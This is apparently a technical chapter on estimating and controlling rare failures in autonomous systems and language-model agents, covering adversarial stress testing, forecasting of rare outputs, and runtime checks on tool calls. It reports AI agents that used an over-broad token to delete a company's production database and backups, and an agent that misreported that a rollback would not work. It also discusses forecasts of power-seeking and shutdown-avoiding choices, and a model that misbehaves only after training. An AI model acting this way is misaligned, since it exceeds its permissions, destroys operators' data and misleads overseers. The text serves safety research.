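A developer who wants to fix an agent may care less about its failure rate than about which failure is most likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second reinforcement learning agent, an adversary, to make the first one fail by controlling the disturbances. The adversary's reward is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

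where $d$ is the distance by which the run missed failure and $p(x\mid s)$ the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. With a large enough $R_E$, the adversary first secures a failure and then looks for the most probable way to cause it. Probability matters because some failure is almost always possible: an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment.

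One version needs no access to the simulator's state, because the adversary picks the seeds of the random number generator and returns to an earlier moment by replaying them. Lee and colleagues used this to find near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They also searched for encounters where ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not. Such encounters show where ACAS X is weaker, but not which system is safer overall, because there may be more encounters where only the predecessor fails.

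The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. On the 100-section bridge from the section on constraints, 98% of crossings end in the river, but the most likely failure, a fall on the first section, happens in only 4% of crossings. Finding no failure also does not prove that there are none. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, often ones that no driver could have avoided. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider range of failures.

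Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Plain testing produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1 in 670. The trained adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. This figure measures the adversary's success, not the truck's safety. Most of the collisions followed a similar pattern.

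Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, which learns to generate varied noise sequences that lead to failure. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) had used one for a simulated four-way intersection in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. In Warner's tests with the truck, the diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but the noise that caused them was far more probable than the adversary's. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and the other five were failures of the planner.

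Warner and colleagues chose the noise distribution in these tests as an upper limit on permissible error, rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They argue that a sensor within this limit should be at least as safe. This may not hold if real errors persist from step to step, like the steering fault in the section on criticality, because noise drawn independently at each step would almost never produce such a sequence.

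### Learning with catastrophes

Developers can also train an agent on the failures they find. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a learned risk score to choose scenarios for training a specialist policy. The score ranks scenarios but is not a calibrated probability. Concentrating training on dangerous cases can worsen performance on ordinary ones. In a small classification test, training data that covered more rare cases and fewer ordinary ones raised accuracy on rare cases from 45% to 77% but lowered it on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%. He, Tian and colleagues therefore keep the original policy and generally switch to the specialist only when the predicted risk is high. The combined systems cut failure rates by 59% to 67% in walking and manipulation tasks, and by 8% to 25% on benchmarks for robots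 that follow instructions.

An earlier method by Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, comes with a guarantee. It treats the choice between $K$ policies as a bandit problem with a test phase followed by deployment. Catastrophes in the test phase are simulated, so they do no harm. On input $x$, policy $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and has a risk of catastrophe $C(x,i)$. A catastrophe incurs a loss of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is very small. This loss makes the range of payoffs very large, and a standard bandit algorithm is impractical because it needs a number of tests proportional to the square of that range.

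Taylor's method draws one input $x$ from the normal distribution $P$ to measure the reward, and another, $x'$, from a guess $\hat q_i$ about where the policy's catastrophes lie. It then scores the policy by

$$S_i = R(x,i) - \min\left\{a(b+\epsilon),\; \frac{P(x')}{\hat q_i(x')}\cdot\frac{C(x',i)}{\tau}\right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The second term in the braces is the importance-weighted penalty, and the first caps it.

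The guarantee requires that some policy carry no risk on any input, and that the guess satisfy $\hat q_i(x) \ge q_i(x)/a$ for every input and every policy, where $q_i(x)$ is the share of policy $i$'s catastrophes that occur on input $x$. Under these conditions, a policy whose true expected penalty is below $b+\epsilon$ never reaches the cap, so its average score is exact. If the true penalty is higher, the capped penalty still averages at least $b+\epsilon$, which is more than any reward can offset, so the method rejects the policy in favour of the safe one.

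With $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau$ of one in a million, and leaving out constants, the bound for a standard algorithm is about $10^{14}$ tests per policy, and Taylor's is about 14,400 if $a = 10$. The first figure overstates how many tests plain testing needs, since 30 million clean runs would be enough to show that a policy's expected penalty is below 0.1. If $a = 1{,}000$, Taylor's bound rises to about 120 million tests and its advantage over plain testing disappears. For the tester who knew about ice but not fog, $a$ is 10,000, because fog causes half the falls but appears in only 1 in 20,000 tests. If the guess leaves out fog, no value of $a$ is large enough.

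A later version drops the separate test phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. At each step, the learner either checks its chosen policy harmlessly but earns nothing, or deploys it without seeing the result. The bounds on both the number of checks and the regret grow as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ steps, whatever the value of $\tau$. For a million steps, that is 100,000, or 10%, ignoring constants. The learner needs estimates of how often to check. These must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant factor too high. The learner still needs a policy that is always safe.

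## Rare harmful actions by language-model agents

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. To get round the problem, it used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It then deleted a storage volume with a single call. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The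 latest restore point was months old, and PocketOS could not fully recover the more recent data.

The deletion was one step of a policy. For a language-model agent, the state includes the text received so far, such as its instructions and the results of earlier steps. Its action is the text it writes next, which may contain a tool call (a request that another program carries out). Most language models don't come with action values, and the number of possible calls is practically unlimited, so the value gap is hard to compute. Researchers instead tend to split the risk of a call into the probability that it is wrong and the damage it would do if it is.

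The damage depends largely on the systems around the agent. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit also deleted data from a production database. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but the user, Lemkin, recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). Unlike the similar mistake described above, this one caused no lasting loss.

### Equal expected losses

Damage can be measured on a scale where 1 is the loss of everything the operator has at stake. On that scale, a call with a 10% chance of causing damage of 0.01 has the same expected loss (probability times damage), 0.001, as a call with a 0.1% chance of causing damage of 1.

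| | 10% chance of 0.01 | 0.1% chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per call | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR at level 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at level 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Worst outcome | 0.01 | 1 |

Even CVaR at level 0.1 does not distinguish the two kinds of call, because the worst tenth of the second kind consists mostly of calls that do no harm. Over 1,000 independent calls, the first kind produces a total loss close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.09, which an operator can plan for. The second kind produces no loss 37% of the time, and otherwise the operator loses everything at least once.

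A test of 100 calls would produce about ten failures of the first kind, but would have a 90% chance of producing none of the second.

### Forecasting from a small test

A language model usually samples its output at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful action the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a query's elicitation probability, $p$, the probability that a sampled output for that query shows the behaviour. This gives more information than recording whether the query produced the behaviour once. A query that has never caused harm may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters when a model answers millions of queries.

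They forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5;
- the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of the $n$ outputs shows the behaviour.

The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it appears at least once.

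All three depend on the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities, most of which lies beyond anything a small test contains. Jones and colleagues extrapolate it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the number of samples grows. They assume that the relevant one is the Gumbel distribution, and they apply it to a transformed score,

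$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a score falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ and solving gives

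$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $k = -1/a$ and $C$ is another constant. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the rest follows.

| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Forecast of the worst-query risk |
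|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If the second measurement were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.003, roughly a fifth of the original forecast. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual queries can change its slope.

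The choice of the Gumbel family rests on an analogy with training, in which a language model's average error falls roughly as a power of the amount of computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles a further round of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but doesn't prove that it holds. The formula implies that $Q(n)$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so it predicts that some query will eventually produce the behaviour almost every time. If a filter kept every elicitation probability below 1%, forecasts from a test with too few queries to reach that limit would be too high.

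### How accurate the forecasts were

In the first set of tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk across as many as 90,000. For aggregate risk, they forecast up to 500,000 queries, which they simulated by drawing queries repeatedly. In the second set, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere.

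The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful answers, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful answers, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
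| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For harmful answers, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, so the rest were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the normal distribution. An operator deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer overestimates to underestimates.

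The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because the questions have only two possible answers. Many probabilities are therefore close to 1, where an error measured in powers of ten cannot be large. In the cases that matter most, where the misaligned answer was not the more likely one for any prompt in the test, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution.

For most harmful answers, the researchers could compute the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model. For an agent, many different calls can do the same harm, so a tester has to sample outputs and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 outputs for each, or at least a million outputs in total. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. If a query's elicitation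 probability is far below 1 in 100, 100 samples will usually contain no harmful outputs, and the estimate will be zero. They suggest importance sampling, described in the last section, to reduce the number of samples needed.

These models only wrote text or chose between two answers, and none carried out an action. Jones and colleagues caution that such choices may not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks. The tests also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, but an adversary who adapts to the model, or a customer who connects it to a new tool, changes the distribution of deployment queries.

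### The probability of a single output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a narrower problem whose answers they can check more closely. They ask how often a random input makes a language model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). The model computes a score for each possible next token, and Wu and Hilton always take the highest-scoring one, so all the randomness is in the input.

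The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they targeted 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rarest tokens occurred only about four times in those inputs, so their reference values have an error of about 50%. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for most of the targets to appear even once with plain sampling.

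In one family of methods, importance sampling, Wu and Hilton use gradients to find inputs that make the target output more likely. The gradients measure how a small change in the input would affect the target's score. One version treats the positions in the input as independent. Another changes one position at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

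The other family, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before scoring the tokens, and extrapolates from their distribution. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 recordings yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

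Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. The recordings then contain about 6.5 extreme values of each part, probably never together. Pairing every recorded value of one part with every recorded value of the other gives about 43 hits among 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. The true probability is 1 in 10,000 if both parts are always extreme on the same inputs, and zero if they never are. Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the method can badly overestimate or underestimate the probability.

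Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation on average. The version that treats positions as independent was better on the smaller models, and the other was better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to the difference between the target's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing a constant.

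Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search for bad inputs can fail. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input shows that training is over might be just as hard to catch by searching.

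The experiment has severe limits for anyone interested in agents. Its inputs are tokens chosen independently of one another, unlike those in real instructions, and the behaviour is a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Harmful plans take many tokens and depend on what the agent's tools return.

### Choosing an estimator by the cost of its errors

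Many of the estimates were exactly zero. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite score, so they first adjusted every method's outputs with a fitted formula. Fitting that formula takes the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

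*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It also introduces an estimator that applies subset simulation, described in the last section, to activations. The estimator starts from a distribution fitted to recorded activations and moves in stages towards activations that produce the target.

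When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new estimator did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. Safety auditors might therefore reasonably prefer it, even though it is less accurate. An idealised form of the new estimator is unbiased, but only for the fitted distribution of activations, and real activations have more extreme values than simple distributions allow. These tests, too, covered only small models and single tokens.

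### Probability times consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues start from the other factor, the damage. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how closely to check each call. It estimates the probability $p$ that the call is wrong and the consequence $c$, between 0 and 1, if it is. The consequence is a fixed severity for each tool multiplied by a factor for the scope of the call, such as the number of records or the amount of money. The expected loss is

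$$r = p\,c.$$

The program also sorts each call into one of four classes of reversibility. A call may only read data, or make a change that one can undo, or make a change that one can compensate for, such as a payment that a refund makes good, or be irreversible. The class determines which checks are possible. A sandbox, an isolated copy in which the call can run first, is available for reversible changes but never for irreversible commitments, while human approval is available only for compensable and irreversible calls. Among the possible checks, the program picks the one with the lowest total of remaining expected loss and cost of checking:

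$$\gamma_m r + \lambda k_m + \mu q_m.$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that check $m$ leaves uncorrected, $k_m$ is the computation it uses, and $q_m$ is the human attention it requires. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ put computation and attention on the same scale as the loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation without a language model, using 6,000 test runs of 20 calls each, repeated with 20 random seeds. They assumed that an automatic check leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. In the table, severe harm means at least one failed call with a consequence of 0.45 or more, and average harm is the total consequence of the failures in a run. Every rule except the first used the same amount of computation.

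| Rule for allocating checks | Runs with severe harm | Average harm | Runs without any error | Calls sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Highest probability of error first | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest consequence first | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Highest product first | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
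| CASEL, automatic checks only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a running budget | 11.8% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL roughly halved severe harm compared with a rule that considers only the probability of error. Much of this reduction came from matching the check to how reversible the call was, since severe harm rose to 15.5% when only automatic checks were available. Ranking calls by the product $pc$ did about as well as the full formula, but the formula sent about 30% fewer calls to a person.

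In the table, ranking by the product gave the lowest average harm, while ranking by consequence alone gave the fewest runs with severe harm but more small errors. An operator who cares mainly about avoiding disasters might prefer ranking by consequence.

The formula does not make this distinction. At the cost weights in the main comparison, CASEL executes an irreversible call without any check if $r$ is below about 0.02, and requests approval only if $r$ is above about 0.05. Both calls in the first table, with $r = 0.001$, would therefore run unchecked, as would a call with a 1% chance of destroying everything.

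### The running total and its limits

The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses of the calls that an agent carries out, whether or not the failures are independent. CASEL can therefore keep a running total and stop executing calls directly once that total reaches a budget. In the simulation, this gave worse results for the same amount of computation, as the last row of the table shows. Once the budget was used up, the program used its checks on harmless calls late in the run.

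Zhang and colleagues prove that the budget limits expected harm from directly executed calls if each estimate of $r$ is at least as high as the true value. Accurate estimates do not satisfy this condition, because they are too low about half the time. In the simulation, the estimates were too low for 54% of the directly executed calls, and actual harm exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10%.

A second theorem lets the operator use past data to choose a threshold for direct execution, so that the average loss per directly executed call stays below a limit $\epsilon$ with a chosen confidence. In tests at 90% confidence, the true average never exceeded the limit. But the limits were around 0.01, which still permits one total loss in 100 calls. The margin for sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to 0.0001 by the same formula would take about 265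 million examples.

The results also depend on the estimates of consequence. When Zhang and colleagues halved these estimates, severe harm rose from 7.0% to 18.8%. The PocketOS deletion suggests how such an underestimate could arise in practice. A program given only the information that backups existed would have rated the call as reversible, but the call also deleted the backups.

### The price of an action against a safe default

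Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats the risk of each action as an insurer would. Before the agent acts, it has to pay a toll from a limited budget. The toll compares the action $a$ with a safe default $a_0$ that serves the same purpose with less authority, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or recording a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out:

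$$\mathrm{toll}(a) = \rho(L \mid a) - \rho(L \mid a_0).$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of the task if the agent takes the stated action and then follows a fixed continuation policy, and $\rho$ is a time-consistent risk measure. The contract fixes the default in advance, because an operator who could choose the default afterwards would pick one that made the toll small.

Chen's standard choice for $\rho$ is the exponential measure $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E[e^{\gamma L}]$, which Coraluppi and Marcus used to connect the average with the worst case. Unlike the product of probability and consequence, it gives different values to the two calls with equal expected losses. If the default is harmless and $\gamma = 10$, the toll is about 0.001 for a 10% chance of losing 0.01 and 0.31 for a 0.1% chance of losing everything. At $\gamma = 1$, the tolls are 0.0010 and 0.0017, so whether the difference is large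 enough to matter depends on the designer's choice of $\gamma$.

Like the impact measures, the toll depends on its baseline. If not sending an email would cause a serious loss, the default is risky, so the toll for sending it may be zero.

An agent might try to avoid a high toll by splitting an action into small pieces, such as felling a forest one tree at a time. Chen's remedy is to set each action's toll to the increase it causes in a function of total exposure. If the function is the square of the total amount refunded, one refund of 100 has a toll of 10,000, and so do 100 refunds of 1 combined. The theorem applies only when exposure is tracked in a single running total. If the total reset each session, an agent that refunded 10 in each of ten sessions would incur a combined toll of only 1,000.

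Another theorem concerns irreversible authority. Suppose that under some plausible model, an action never leads to a smaller loss than its default and sometimes leads to a larger one, and that nothing the agent does afterwards can close the gap. If the risk measure responds to that gap, the action has a strictly positive price. This last condition nearly states the conclusion. The more informative result is that permitting the action increases the capital an insurer needs to hold against the agent's worst permitted action only if the new action is riskier than everything the agent may already do. Giving a second dangerous permission to an agent that already has a worse one therefore adds nothing to this figure, although it adds another way to cause harm.

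Chen also proves a guarantee for a version of the running total. The program executes an action only if an upper bound on its toll fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts that bound from the budget. If all the bounds hold at once with probability $1-\delta$, the true tolls add up to no more than the initial budget with at least that probability. Using upper bounds instead of best estimates avoids the flaw in CASEL's budget, but the bounds must be valid for an agent whose behaviour depends on them, which standard statistical methods generally don't guarantee.

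These results are theoretical and concern a model of the agent and its losses. Chen leaves the experiments to a companion paper and does not claim that tolls lead to better outcomes. An agent without a safer way to do its job may stop doing it.

### When review comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses. In their version, an agent's expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius (how much it affects). They then compare preventing the action, by removing the agent's ability to take it, with detecting and reversing it after it has started.

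Detection and reversal provably cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. If the operator limits the tail of the losses and the irreversible part alone exceeds that limit, no amount of monitoring or rollback can bring the agent within it. A related theorem for continuous monitoring shows that the probability of an irreversible event is the same under every monitoring policy and depends only on how often the opportunity for it arises.

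The proof explicitly assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so its conclusion is hardly surprising. The simulation in *CASEL* assumes nearly the opposite, that human approval removes 96% of the errors in irreversible calls. The two are compatible if approval comes before the call and the system waits for an answer, because approval is then in effect a form of prevention. The theorem applies to cases like PocketOS, where a single call completed the deletion and nothing stopped it. Fortune reports that after the incident at Replit, its chief executive announced safeguards for both prevention and recovery. Separating the development and production databases prevents the mistake, while a better rollback system helps only if the data are recoverable.

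Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument to many agents that share one underlying model. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action on a given day. If their failures are independent, two or more fail on about one day in 200, and all 100 practically never do. If a shared flaw causes every failure, all 100 fail together on one day in 1,000. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases. When agents share such a flaw, adding more of them does not make it less likely that they all fail together. The paper is preliminary, its numerical parameters are illustrative, and its results are theorems about a mathematical model of agents.

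### Assessing a change from existing logs

An operator who decides to add a preventive check would like to know its effect before switching it on. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine how much of the answer is already in the logs of the current system. Suppose a second model scores the risk of every call, and the operator plans a gate that blocks calls with a score above 0.94. Replaying a logged run under the new rule leads to one of three cases:

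- the gate would never have acted, so the logged outcome stands;
- the gate would have stopped the run, and the operator decides in advance how to count a stopped run;
- the gate would have refused a call and let the agent try something else, which the log cannot show.

If a run has four calls with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a gate that stops the run acts at the third call. It prevents harm from the fourth call but is too late to prevent harm from the second. A log that records only whether harm occurred does not show which call caused it, however many runs the log contains. In the experiments, the upper limit on harm calculated from the log was up to 2.5 times as high when the timing was left out.

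In the third case, the operator can estimate only a range for the new harm rate from the log. If 5% of runs would continue after a refusal, and another 1% involve harm but never trigger the gate, the new harm rate is between 1% and 6%. To narrow the range, the operator can restore a saved copy of the system from the moment of refusal and let the agent continue.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with real agents that issued commands in a sandbox. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked runs from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests with half as many agent calls. The predicted harm rates were within 0.015 of the live rates, the margin the researchers had set beforehand.

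The replay method assumes that nothing else in the system changes and that the agent does not change its behaviour because it expects the gate. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, the predictions failed. The margin of 0.015 is also much larger than the probabilities in the first half of this section. A gate could raise the rate of a disastrous call from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a prediction that missed the increase would still be within the margin.
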